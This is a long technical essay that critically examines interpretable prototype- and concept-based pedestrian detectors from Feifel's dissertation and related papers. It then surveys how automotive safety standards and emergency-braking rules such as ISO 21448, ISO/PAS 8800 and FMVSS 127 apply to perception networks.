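The idea comes from ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019 to identify bird species. The network learns feature vectors typical of each species, called prototypes, and classifies a photograph by how similar its features are to these prototypes. *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2021) adapts this method to pedestrians, using prototypes intended to represent the centres of different types of pedestrians.

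The version in Feifel's dissertation starts from the CSP layout and changes the branch that scores each cell as a possible centre. The detector first calculates the squared distance between the cell's features z and each prototype p:

d = Σ (z_k − p_k)²

For example, the distance between a cell with the features (0.9, 0.2) and a prototype at (0.8, 0.4) is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The detector turns this into a normalised similarity by subtracting it from the mean m of the distances in training and dividing by their standard deviation s, so a higher number means greater similarity. If m is 0.35 and s is 0.1, the normalised similarity is (0.35 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 3, which means the distance is three standard deviations below the training mean.

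The last two steps combine the four prototypes into a probability:

p(centre) = σ( Σ α_l · (m_l − d_l) / s_l + η )

Here l runs over the prototypes, and training sets the weights α and the constant η. If the normalised similarities are 3, 1, 2 and 0, each weight is 0.5, and η is −1, then the sum is 2 and the probability is 0.88.

Two extra terms in the training objective arrange the latent space around the prototypes. The clustering term adds up the distances between pedestrian centres and their nearest prototype, so reducing it pulls each centre and its nearest prototype together. The separation term adds up the same distances for background cells but with a minus sign, so reducing it pushes the background away from the prototypes. Each term has a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the error in the centre scores.

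The 2021 version measured similarity as the logarithm of (d + 1) / (d + 0.0001). This gives 9.2 for a perfect match but only 0.69 at a distance of 1, so it rewards very close matches much more strongly than the later version.

### Why the prototypes looked alike

To find out what the four prototypes had learned, Feifel displayed the five pedestrians closest to each one, but found it hard to see what distinguished the groups. An engineer could therefore tell which prototype contributed most to a detection, but not what that prototype represented.

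Little in the training pushes the prototypes to differ. All four are used to tell pedestrian centres from background, and no label assigns children to one prototype and cyclists to another. A third term in the training objective also works against specialisation. Feifel added it because training might otherwise use only one prototype. It uses the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to compare a pedestrian's distances to the four prototypes. If the distances are 1, 3, 3 and 3, the coefficient is 0.15. If all four are equal, it is zero. The term is therefore smallest when every pedestrian is equally far from every prototype, in which case the prototypes would not separate pedestrians into recognisable types. Feifel was aware of this risk and gave the term a low weight of 0.01.

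His plots of the distances fit this explanation. For all four prototypes, the distances for both pedestrian centres and background lie between about 2.42 and 2.44. The two groups are clearly separate at this scale, and normalisation enlarges the gap enough for the detector to use it. But a difference of less than 1 per cent hardly supports describing a pedestrian as "close" to a prototype and the background as far away.

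The 2021 paper contradicts itself about whether background cells or correctly detected pedestrians are closer to the prototypes. According to the text, background cells are generally closer, but a figure caption gives the opposite order. The text refers to a plot of similarities, so Feifel and colleagues may have misread low similarities as short distances. The formula doesn't settle the question, because it allows negative weights, and with a negative weight, a greater distance would count in favour of a pedestrian.

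### One vector for each body part

The concept-based detector avoids the naming problem by using labels. During training, it receives masks for heads, torsos, arms and legs, and it learns one vector for each. It then decides separately for every cell and body part:

p(head) = σ( β · (m − d) / s + η )

This is the earlier formula with a single vector, and β and η are again learned numbers. The detector marks the cell as "head" if the result is above 0.5. The function σ returns exactly 0.5 when its input is zero, so the limit d* follows from

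β · (m − d*) / s + η = 0

d* = m + (η / β) · s

Feifel calls this the critical distance. With m = 1, s = 0.3, β = 2 and η = −1, it is 0.85. A cell at a distance of 0.4 has a probability of 0.95 and counts as head, while a cell at 1.0 has a probability of 0.27 and doesn't. (The dissertation prints the formula with a minus sign before the mean. In this example that would give −1.15, which is impossible for a squared distance.)

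For each cell, an engineer can thus see four distances, four limits and by how much the cell passed or failed. This only works if β is positive. The limit for heads depends on m and s, which come from the training images and stay the same in use, so training on other images can change it.

The training objective again contains a term that pulls the cells of a body part towards its vector. Another term pushes away the background and the other body parts, but it concentrates on cells that are too close. It aims for a distance of three times d*. For a critical distance of 0.5, the target is therefore 1.5, and the penalty is

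( ψ · (1.5 − d) )²

The factor ψ is 1 at the critical distance and falls to 0.01 at a distance of 1.0. The penalty for a background cell falls from 1 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.000025 at 1.0. Inside the critical distance, ψ rises steeply, reaching 100 for a background cell that coincides with the vector. Training therefore focuses on the cells that the detector confuses, or nearly confuses, with a body part.

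A short distance to the "leg" vector doesn't prove that the detector has recognised a leg by its shape. Each cell's features depend on a large receptive field, so they can also reflect the pavement next to the leg. Post-hoc analysis has the same problem, but a concept model attached afterwards may also measure something the detector ignores, whereas this detector uses the distance to draw its body-part mask.

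### What the boxes depend on

The detector gets the centre, size and position of each box from a parallel branch that works much like CSP, not from the mask. Both branches start from the same features, so training on body parts can influence the boxes, but the detector doesn't use the distances to the four vectors to calculate the centre score. Feifel connects the branches afterwards by keeping a box only if it contains at least part of one body-part mask.

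This rule can remove a false box around a lamp post, but it can't add a box for a missed pedestrian. If the mask clearly shows a head and two legs but the box branch gives the person's centre a low score, the detector returns no box for that person. An engineer could add the rule from Schwalbe's monitor, which raises an alarm when it finds a body part without a person, and the better masks might make that rule more reliable. But this too would only check the detector, without explaining how it finds people.

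The rule also explains little about a correct box. A single arm satisfies it as well as a complete body does, even if the arm belongs to a neighbour in a crowd. The rule doesn't show whether the box branch used the arm, the person's outline or the kerb. To find out, an engineer would need the interventions described earlier, such as replacing the leg features and measuring how the box changes. Feifel's experiments don't answer this because they measure boxes and masks separately.

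The older prototype-based detector is therefore easier to explain in one respect. Its centre score, which decides whether there is a detection, comes directly from the distances to the prototypes. Only the size and position of the box have no such explanation, although the prototypes themselves have no assigned meaning.

To recognise people fully by their body parts, a detector would have to combine a head, torso and limbs into one person and draw a box around them. Feifel and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the network learn parts of pedestrians and a later step group them into individuals. The dissertation, defended in December 2025, still lists this as future work and proposes using graph neural networks, which could learn how body parts connect.

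No detector from 2025 or 2026 seems to detect pedestrians by combining named body parts. The explanations from *PIEDet* (2026) are informative only to the extent that people can recognise its prototypes. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) applies concepts only after a conventional detector has found the object.

### Do the new designs miss fewer people?

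Feifel compares each design with a baseline that performs the same tasks. The baseline for the prototype-based detector is his CSP-like detector, which only returns boxes. The baseline for the concept-based detector is the CSP-like detector with an added branch that draws body-part masks without concept vectors. The concept-based detector and its baseline use the same body-part labels, and both apply the rule that a box must contain a body part.

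The second baseline is necessary because the masks alone change the results. With the MDLA feature extractor on real images, adding the masks lowered the ghost version of the filtered miss rate for clearly visible people in the foreground from 1.16 to 0.24 per cent. But the version that counts all false positives rose from 2.18 to 3.03 per cent. The detector apparently produced fewer boxes in empty places and more badly placed boxes around real people. Without this baseline, an engineer might credit the concept vectors with an effect that came from the labels or the rule.

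The table shows the filtered miss rates, in per cent, for clearly visible people. "Real" stands for CityPersons and "synthetic" for SynPeDS, and each detector was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on.

| Images and feature extractor | Detector | Foreground, ghost version | Background, ghost version | Foreground, all false positives | Background, all false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
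| Real, MDLA | Boxes only | 1.16 | 3.07 | 2.18 | 5.07 |
| Real, MDLA | Prototype-based | 0.16 | 3.66 | 0.92 | 6.89 |
| Synthetic, MDLA | Boxes and ordinary masks | 2.71 | 1.95 | 3.76 | 3.29 |
| Synthetic, MDLA | Concept-based | 2.44 | 1.69 | 3.45 | 3.18 |
| Synthetic, HRNet | Boxes and ordinary masks | 3.24 | 1.79 | 4.69 | 3.22 |
| Synthetic, HRNet | Concept-based | 3.38 | 1.92 | 4.68 | 3.24 |

The prototype-based detector's improvement in the foreground, from 1.16 to 0.16 per cent, corresponds to only about four of the 416 people there. In the last two columns, it misses about five fewer people in the foreground but about twelve more of the 662 clearly visible people in the background. This may be a good trade-off for a car at 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h the people in the background are also within the braking distance.

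With MDLA, the concept-based detector is better on all four of these measures, but with HRNet it is slightly worse on three of them. Feifel nevertheless writes that it is better on all of them. The differences are small. The synthetic test set has 2,083 clearly visible people in the foreground, so the gain of 0.27 percentage points with MDLA amounts to about six people, and the loss of 0.14 points with HRNet to about three. Repeating the training with different random starting values could easily change the results by this much, and Feifel reports no repeated runs. He also used the test images to choose the training states, as he did for the baselines.

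Which of the two detectors misses fewer people can depend on which false positives are counted and how many are allowed. At 0.1 ghost detections per image, the concept-based detector missed 43 of the 2,083 people and its baseline missed 47. At one false positive of any kind per image, the concept-based detector missed 40 and the baseline missed 36. The baseline missed fewer people in the background at both settings, with about 20 missed compared with about 30 at one false positive per image.

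The masks were also about equally good. Averaged over the four body parts in the foreground, the concept-based detector with MDLA had an IoU of 0.887, compared with 0.875 for the baseline. With HRNet, the baseline led by 0.880 to 0.873. (Feifel's own averages are higher, apparently because they include the background as a fifth class.) Schwalbe's concept models reached only 0.33 for arms in Mask R-CNN, but the labels are too different for a direct comparison. Since the baseline does about as well, the high scores come from training on exact masks of synthetic people rather than from the concept vectors.

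### What cluster quality measures

If the concept vectors change neither the boxes nor the masks very much, their main benefit must be the order they create in the latent space. Feifel measures this with a score derived from the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure for clusters:

quality = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For "head", a is the distance from head cells to the head vector, and b is the distance from background cells to it. If a typical head cell is at 0.15 and a typical background cell is at 1.0, the quality is 0.85. The quality is 1 for perfect separation and negative if the background cells are closer to the vector than the head cells are.

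With median distances, the concept-based detector scored 0.85 on average and the baseline 0.52. The baseline has no concept vectors, so Feifel used the average features of each body part instead. The concept-based detector's advantage was largest for heads (0.85 compared with 0.43) and smallest for arms (0.82 compared with 0.58).

A stricter version of the score uses nearly the largest distance for a and nearly the smallest for b. This raises a and lowers b, so the stricter score should never be higher than the original. The baseline's score falls as expected, from 0.52 to −0.19, but the concept-based detector's score rises from 0.85 to 0.91, which the definition rules out. Either the columns are mixed up or the calculation differs from the formula, so the exact values are uncertain.

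The concept-based detector has a smaller advantage on standard measures. Its ordinary silhouette coefficient was 0.29, compared with 0.10 for the baseline. Its Davies–Bouldin index, for which lower is better, was 1.60, compared with 1.61. Feifel argues that the silhouette coefficient is unsuitable because it treats the background as a single cluster, although background cells can lie anywhere as long as they are away from the body parts. The objection is reasonable, but the large advantage then appears mainly in the measure he designed for his detector.

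More fundamentally, the score measures what the model was trained to improve. Training shortens the distances in a and lengthens those in b, so a higher score on new images shows that the training worked and carried over to them. It doesn't show that the baseline confuses body parts with background. Suppose the baseline has head cells at (5, 0) and (5, 10) and a background cell at (3, 5). The centre for "head" is the average of the two head cells, (5, 5), and the squared distance from it is 25 for both head cells and 4 for the background cell. The quality is (4 − 25) / 25 = −0.84. Yet a weighted sum with a threshold of 4 on the first feature classifies all three cells correctly. The baseline's good masks suggest that something like this happens in practice.

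Feifel recognises that anyone can calculate the score for an ordinary detector too. He argues that only the concept-based design implies that body parts should form tight clusters, a prediction the score can test. Cluster quality is therefore a sensible way to check whether the distances can be read as intended, but it cannot replace counting missed pedestrians.

### A t-test on pixels

Feifel also tested whether the distances for body parts and background differ significantly. For each body part, he took the cells that the detector had recognised correctly and an equal number of random background cells. He paired them, calculated the differences in distance and applied a t-test:

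t = mean difference / (σ / √N)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of pairs. The result was significant at the 0.01 level for all four body parts.

Recognised leg cells are expected to be closer to the vector than random background cells. The detector recognises a leg cell only if its distance is below the critical distance, so the test selects these cells by the same distance it then measures, and it leaves out legs that the detector overlooked. Random background cells must mostly lie beyond the critical distance, or the masks would be full of false legs.

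The large number of cells makes the test even easier to pass. With 100,000 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.5, a mean difference of 0.01 gives t = 6.3, far above the limit of about 2.6. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but neighbouring cells on the same leg are nearly identical. And two groups can have different means but overlap a great deal.

The share of background cells inside the critical distance would be more useful, particularly if an engineer calculated it separately for each image. According to Feifel, such errors occur mainly at the borders between body parts or between a body part and the background, where they matter little. A cluster of them in the middle of an empty pavement would be more serious.

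He did use the quality score for one more informative test, in which he altered the images. Changes in brightness and saturation had no measurable effect. A shift in colour lowered the strict score by 0.11 and the median score by 0.04. Of these changes, the training had included only those in brightness, so the stability under different saturation is a real result. However, the score measures the order of the latent space, not the number of people missed.

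### From synthetic to real streets

Body-part labels are expensive for real photographs but free for computer-generated images, because the program that draws a person can also record where each body part is. But detectors trained on computer-generated images usually do badly on real ones. Feifel expected concept vectors to help, since a person can recognise an arm in either kind of image.

He trained the detectors on 9,885 synthetic images from SynPeDS and tested them on real ones from CityPersons. He then adapted the concept-based detector with 2,975 real training images, using provisional labels from a frozen copy of the detector instead of the images' own labels. Boxes that the copy scores above 0.6 count as pedestrians, those between 0.1 and 0.6 are ignored, and those below 0.1 count as background. Training also pulls cells that the copy confidently marks as "leg" towards the leg vector,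 as it does for synthetic images.

A second copy, the "student", learns from both these provisional labels and the synthetic images. The final detector is a running average of the student's states, which is steadier than any single one. During adaptation, the detector also updates the mean and standard deviation of its distances on real images, so the critical distances adjust to the new surroundings.

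This procedure poses a safety risk because it can reinforce the original detector's most confident misses. For example, if the frozen copy gives a real pedestrian a score of 0.05, the student learns to classify that person as background.

The table gives the results on real images in per cent. The last column includes the background class.

| Detector | Training | Foreground, ghost version | Background, ghost version | IoU of the masks, foreground |
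|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with ordinary masks | Synthetic | 11.74 | 19.73 | 47.9 |
| Concept-based | Synthetic | 9.98 | 17.53 | 60.1 |
| Concept-based, adapted | Synthetic with labels, real without | 3.09 | 9.27 | 66.7 |
| Baseline with ordinary masks | Real with labels | 0.24 | 3.58 | 74.9 |

The concept vectors improve the masks most clearly, raising their IoU by 12 percentage points before any adaptation. The boxes improve much less, by 1.76 points in the foreground, or about seven of 416 people. This fits the design, in which the vectors produce the masks and affect the boxes only indirectly.

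The large drop from 9.98 to 3.09 per cent comes from the additional training on real images. Ordinary detectors can also learn from their own provisional labels, but Feifel didn't adapt the baseline in this way, so it is unclear how much of the drop required concept vectors. Even after adaptation, the detector missed about 13 of the 416 people, while the baseline trained on real labels missed about one.

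The adaptation also relied on some labels. During training, Feifel evaluated the detector on the labelled validation images and kept the version that performed best. A manufacturer with no labelled images from a new country couldn't select a version this way, and would probably get a somewhat worse detector.

An earlier paper, *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection Based on Semantic Concepts* (Feifel, Bonarens and Köster, 2023), reports a less encouraging comparison. It uses the standard log-average miss rate on the reasonable subset of CityPersons, after training on real labels or only on synthetic ones. Some versions of the detector contain an "hourglass", an extra block of layers that shrinks the activation map and enlarges it again.

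| Detector | Real labels | Synthetic labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | 9.6% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary masks | 9.0% | 36.4% |
| Ordinary masks, hourglass | 10.8% | 35.6% |
| Concept-based | 14.2% | 41.0% |
| Concept-based, hourglass | 13.3% | 34.0% |

After synthetic training, the concept-based detector is the best of the five with the hourglass and the worst without it, so its advantage depends on the hourglass, an added component unrelated to concepts.

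Changing the training images had a larger effect than the choice of design. Feifel and colleagues varied properties such as brightness and blur, and covered body parts and backgrounds with random textures so that the detector would rely more on shape. These changes, together with a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, lowered the concept-based detector's miss rate from 34.0 to 28.7 per cent. Adapting the detector to unlabelled real images lowered it further, to 23.0 per cent. Feifel and colleagues present this as an improvement of 16.6 percentage points over the detector that only returns boxes, but that detector had neither the altered images nor the adaptation.

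### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Feifel concludes from his results that making a network interpretable doesn't necessarily reduce its performance. Many researchers have assumed that a network loses accuracy when its reasoning becomes easier to follow. Feifel traces this assumption to an announcement by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, and notes that Cynthia Rudin, a leading advocate of interpretable models, has criticised it.

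His results on synthetic images support this. The concept-based detector and its baseline perform so similarly that neither is convincingly better. The prototype-based detector also shows no general loss in performance, although it does better on nearby pedestrians and worse on those further away.

The first prototype-based detector had a log-average miss rate of 13.78 per cent on CityPersons. Feifel and colleagues compared it with a simplified version of CSP, which reached 14.90 per cent in their table and 15.52 per cent in their text. With one prototype instead of four, their detector's miss rate was 14.72 per cent, almost the same as the simplified CSP's. The complete CSP reached 11.00 per cent, but it also corrects the position of each centre and averages the network's weights during training, which the prototype-based detector did not do. The comparison with the simplified version is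 fair, but it doesn't show that the advantage would remain in a fully developed detector.

The results with real labels are the strongest evidence that the concept-based approach makes a detector less accurate. In the 2023 paper, the concept-based detector had a miss rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for the version with ordinary masks. This is the most relevant comparison for a manufacturer with plenty of labelled photographs, but the dissertation doesn't repeat it, and its tests of the concept-based detector begin with training on synthetic data.

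But that detector had also failed to learn heads, one of its four concepts. Its IoU was 0.0 for heads, compared with 0.64 for arms and 0.70 for legs. The baseline reached 0.75 for heads on the same images, so the labels were good enough to learn from. Something went wrong in training the head vector, and the same fault may have made the bounding boxes worse through the shared features. The poor result could therefore have been caused by concept vectors in general or by one failed training run.

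To settle this, researchers would have to train the concept-based detector and its baseline several times on the same real labels, tuning both with equal effort. They would also have to choose the training states on one set of images and compare them on another. If the head vector then worked and the miss rate was still five points higher, that would show that the concept-based design makes detection worse.

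## What do safety standards and vehicle approval rules require of a perception network?

A manufacturer of vehicles with pedestrian detectors faces engineering standards, approval law and performance tests. Engineering standards describe how a company should develop a safe system. They are voluntary, but car makers usually require suppliers by contract to follow them. Approval law sets the conditions under which a vehicle may be sold. In the European Union, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test them afterwards and order a recall.

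A performance test measures a single function, for example by driving a car towards a dummy. Some of these tests are part of the law, while others only produce consumer ratings, such as Euro NCAP's stars. Following engineering standards is neither necessary for a car to pass a braking test nor enough to guarantee that it does.

### One missed pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a man in a dark coat crosses the road at dusk, 30 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h. With the camera assumed earlier, he appears 113 pixels tall, and nothing hides him. The detector scores him 0.3, below its threshold of 0.5, so it returns no box and the car doesn't brake.

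The second edition of ISO 26262 (2018) covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could still prevent the accident. The rating determines how thorough their work must be. If a fault makes a driverless vehicle miss a pedestrian, the injury could be fatal, vehicles encounter pedestrians often and no driver can intervene, so the hazard gets the strictest of the four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, ASIL D.

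They would then look for a fault that could explain the miss. For example, radiation might flip a bit in the memory that holds the detector's weights. In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and ruin the calculations that depend on it. Error-correcting memory prevents this. A programmer might also have swapped the image's red and blue channels, which a software test should reveal.

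Feifel points out that functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, only considers whether the network processes the image correctly and outputs its predictions. If the camera works, the weights are those that training produced, and the computer does every multiplication correctly, there is no fault in this sense. The network can still miss someone if twilight or motion blur changes the pixels enough.

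ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers this case. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", often shortened to SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in the design itself. The miss now has a different explanation:

1. Dusk and a dark coat produce an image with little contrast. This is the triggering condition.
2. The detector generalises poorly to such images, which is a functional insufficiency.
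3. It returns no box for the man, so the output contains a false negative.
4. The car continues at 50 km/h, which is the hazardous behaviour.

Engineers can break this chain by adding dusk images to the training data, installing a thermal camera or making the car drive more slowly in poor light. They then have to test the known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. If nobody had thought of dark coats at dusk, this case would have been one of the unknown dangerous situations, which are the hardest to reduce because no test list contains them.

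Feifel also counts a lack of interpretability as a functional insufficiency. That stretches the term, because poor interpretability makes the cause of a missed detection harder to find but doesn't cause the miss. A network that is hard to interpret can still detect every pedestrian.

The line between faults and insufficiencies is also less clear for networks than for other components. *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) describes wrong behaviour that a network has learned as a systematic fault and looks for ways to deal with it under ISO 26262. Feifel assigns much the same problem to ISO 21448. If annotators had overlooked people in dark clothes when labelling the training images, both descriptions would be reasonable, because someone made a mistake during development and the resulting detector generalises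 badly. Making sure that one of the two safety teams takes responsibility for the problem matters more than how it is classified.

### Why methods for checking code don't work on weights

ISO 26262 can still help with much of the software around a network. For example, a line of ordinary code calculates CSP's box width by multiplying the predicted height by 0.41. A reviewer can check this line against the written requirement.

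DO-178C, the aviation standard that Feifel uses for comparison, makes this link systematic. Engineers break each general requirement into detailed ones, write code for those, and must be able to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and all code back to a requirement. They can't do this for an individual weight in a pedestrian detector, because the weight has its value only because that value reduced the training error in combination with millions of others. Feifel writes that a requirements-based development process seems impossible for such black-box networks.

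The requirement is also incomplete. "Detect every pedestrian within 48 metres" is clear to a person, but it doesn't define which patterns of pixels count as a pedestrian. If engineers could write down that definition, they could program the detector by hand.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Suppose a program brakes if a person is in the car's path and the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 strongly recommends tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition being true alone. Programming errors often occur in untested combinations of conditions.

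A convolutional network performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so processing a single photograph of an empty road executes nearly all of its code. A test with no pedestrian in it therefore achieves close to 100 per cent code coverage.

Engineers could instead record which features are active. Many layers replace negative values with zero, so each feature is either on or off. With 256 features, a single cell has 2²⁵⁶ possible patterns (a 78-digit number), so no test could cover more than a tiny share. A weaker requirement, that each feature is on once and off once, is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't show that the detector finds people at dusk.

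Schwalbe and Schels divide the failures of networks into three groups: sensitivity to small changes in the image, a wrong internal representation or logic, and poor generalisation from unrepresentative training data. Testing can reveal examples of all three, but they argue that the possible images are so varied that engineers also need evidence that the network's internal structure makes sense.

They propose writing requirements for the network in terms of concepts. For example, the network should detect pedestrians equally well whatever colour their clothes are. The failure with the dark coat violated this requirement. Solvers, programs that search for violations of a rule, could then check some of these requirements automatically. They also propose splitting the network at layers whose outputs people can understand, which would restore some of the modularity of ordinary software by letting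 engineers test and improve each part separately.

Neither proposal was close to use in a vehicle. The paper's experiment only located digits inside a small traffic-sign classifier for images of 48 by 48 pixels, and it didn't verify any rules or split a network. An engineer can also test the clothing requirement without concepts, by changing the coat's colour in the test images and counting how many more people the detector misses.

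### Standards written for AI and automated driving

ISO closed part of the gap in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Feifel's dissertation describes ISO/PAS 8800 as still under development, although it had been out for a year when he defended the dissertation. The specification applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it covers a specialised pedestrian detector in an ordinary car.

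The specification covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so an engineer investigating the case of the man at dusk can use it for the poor generalisation, the overlooked labels and the flipped bit. It concentrates on machine learning but, according to its abstract, doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to include instructions for probing an activation map.

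According to the contents list of ISO/PAS 8800, engineers instead have to derive safety requirements for the AI component, including limits on how often wrong outputs occur, and choose metrics and thresholds. A long chapter covers datasets from their requirements to their maintenance, including a separate safety analysis. In the dusk example, engineers should notice at this stage that the training images contain few people in low light. Other chapters cover component tests, the choice between virtual and physical testing, and data from vehicles in use. A manufacturer that later retrains the network has to consider validation and approval again.

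The chapters on requirements, data, testing and safety analysis have no section on interpretability. One section covers categories of evidence for an assurance argument, and another covers the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Engineers could submit concept results under these sections, but the headings don't indicate that they must.

In February 2026, ISO moved the specification to the stage "International Standard to be revised". The 2024 edition remains available and valid in the meantime.

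Two other documents cover the whole automated vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems and replaces an earlier technical report. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around a safety case. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, including machine learning, but sets no minimum performance for a detector. The table compares the five documents.

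| Document | Edition | What it requires for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Control of faults in hardware and software, with no specific criteria for learned features |
| ISO 21448 | First full edition, 2022 | Analysis of weaknesses and triggering conditions, and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024, marked for revision | Requirements, data, tests and safety analysis for the AI component |
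| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Evidence for the whole automated driving system, to which the detector contributes |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case that covers machine learning, with no fixed test or pass mark |

All five call for evidence that goes beyond a successful braking test, but none prescribes concept analysis or a minimum level of interpretability.

### The American braking tests

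The US rule is the easiest to describe exactly because it consists mainly of tests. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 applies to passenger cars and to other vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms. According to the official online text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a vehicle must warn the driver of an imminent collision with a pedestrian and brake by itself at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h. In the tests, the speed ranges are narrower:

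| Situation | Dummy | Car's speed | Dummy's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right, hit near the car's right side | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
| Crossing from the right, hit in the middle | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |
| Crossing from the left, hit in the middle | Adult | 10–60 km/h | 8 km/h | Day |
| Stepping out from behind two parked cars | Child | 10–50 km/h | 5 km/h | Day |
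| Standing in the road, facing away | Adult | 10–55 km/h | 0 km/h | Day and dark |
| Walking along the road, away from the car | Adult | 10–65 km/h | 5 km/h | Day and dark |

The car passes a run if it gives a warning and brakes without touching the dummy. The tester may choose any speed in the range, so a manufacturer can't prepare for only a few fixed speeds. In the dark, the tester uses both low and high beams.

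The child test leaves the least time to react. The parked cars stand at least 2.2 metres from the path of the test car's centre. At 5 km/h, the dummy covers this distance in about 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres. On the prescribed track surface, with a friction coefficient of 1.02, ideal braking takes just under 10 metres. The system therefore has about 0.9 seconds to detect the dummy, decide and build up full braking force. Detecting the child half a second after it appears may be fast enough to pass the test, but a full second is too slow.

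In November 2024, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the scenario and some details of the warning signals.

### What a detector can miss and still pass

Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux on the road surface, and dark tests allow no more than 0.2 lux. Dusk falls between these values, as does a street under ordinary lamps, often lit at around 10 lux, so the tests include no case like the man in the dark coat. A network that works in bright light and in headlights may well work at dusk too, but the tests don't show whether it does.

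FMVSS 127 tests use a child dummy only in daylight, but the detectors studied by Li and colleagues missed children most often at night. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard with a detector that rarely recognises a child in the dark.

The road is also dry, there is no rain or fog, and apart from the parked cars in the child test, no objects stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path on either side. The good grip shortens the distance at which the detector has to work. In Feifel's formula, the track's friction coefficient reduces the braking distance at 50 km/h from 45 metres to about 21. At 60 km/h it is still only about 27 metres, so a car could pass the test even if its detector missed most of the people between 24 and 48 metres away, the range Feifel calls the background.

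The number of runs also limits what a test can show. If a car passes 100 independent runs without a collision, its true failure rate is below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, by a common rule of thumb. That many runs can reveal a bad system, but they can't show that a good one fails less than once in 10,000 encounters. Repeating the same dummy, clothing and road also makes the runs less independent than the calculation assumes.

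The standard has two tests for unnecessary braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. Neither test includes a lamp post, a poster of a person or any other object that a camera might mistake for a pedestrian.

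In the original 2024 rule, available on govinfo, NHTSA discussed whether manufacturers could document that they had followed a process standard instead of meeting test requirements. The standard in force still includes the tests.

FMVSS 127 also requires the system to check itself continuously and show a warning light if it detects a malfunction, including reduced performance caused by a blocked sensor. This wouldn't necessarily help the man at dusk, because the detector that misses him has no fault and its camera has a clear view, so the warning light may stay off. A runtime monitor that recognised the missed person could help, but the standard doesn't require one.

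These requirements apply to the vehicle rather than its perception network. A manufacturer may use radar alone, an ordinary detector or one built around concepts, and doesn't have to explain any of them as long as the vehicle complies.

### The disputed deadline

As of December 2026, most manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate for vehicles built from 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. In a notice of proposed rulemaking, NHTSA proposes to move these dates to September 2031 and September 2032. The public can comment for 60 days after the notice appears in the Federal Register. The dates have not changed yet, although NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, gives the impression that they have.

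The proposal follows a long period of uncertainty. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, April 2026) described how litigation and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration had left manufacturers unsure whether the rule would take effect and in what form.

NHTSA justifies the delay with preliminary tests of 2025 model year cars, which did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency warns in the notice that they might be unable to certify some and therefore be prohibited from selling them. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, quotes this passage. The agency is also asking for data on braking without cause.

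Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous for everyone on the road. It finds the decision especially confusing because the same department wants to speed up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the systems' weakness in the dark. A strict deadline would push manufacturers to improve cars that still hit dummies, but it might also lead to systems that brake too readily.

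The proposal would also introduce procedures to check that a system detects its own malfunctions and alerts the driver. It would not require manufacturers to show why a camera network fails in low light.

### Braking rules in Europe

UN Regulation No. 152 sets the corresponding test for passenger cars and light vans in Europe and many other countries. It covers vehicle speeds from 20 to 60 km/h and pedestrians crossing at up to 5 km/h. The vehicle must avoid a collision at the lower speeds, but at the higher ones a collision is acceptable if the vehicle has slowed enough. The *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* from 4activeSystems, a test equipment manufacturer, lists the higher speeds and the ban on any contact as the main differences in the American standard.

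The manufacturer must also document the safety of the electronic control system for the approval authority. This gives the authority more insight than a braking test alone, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to identify what the network's features represent.

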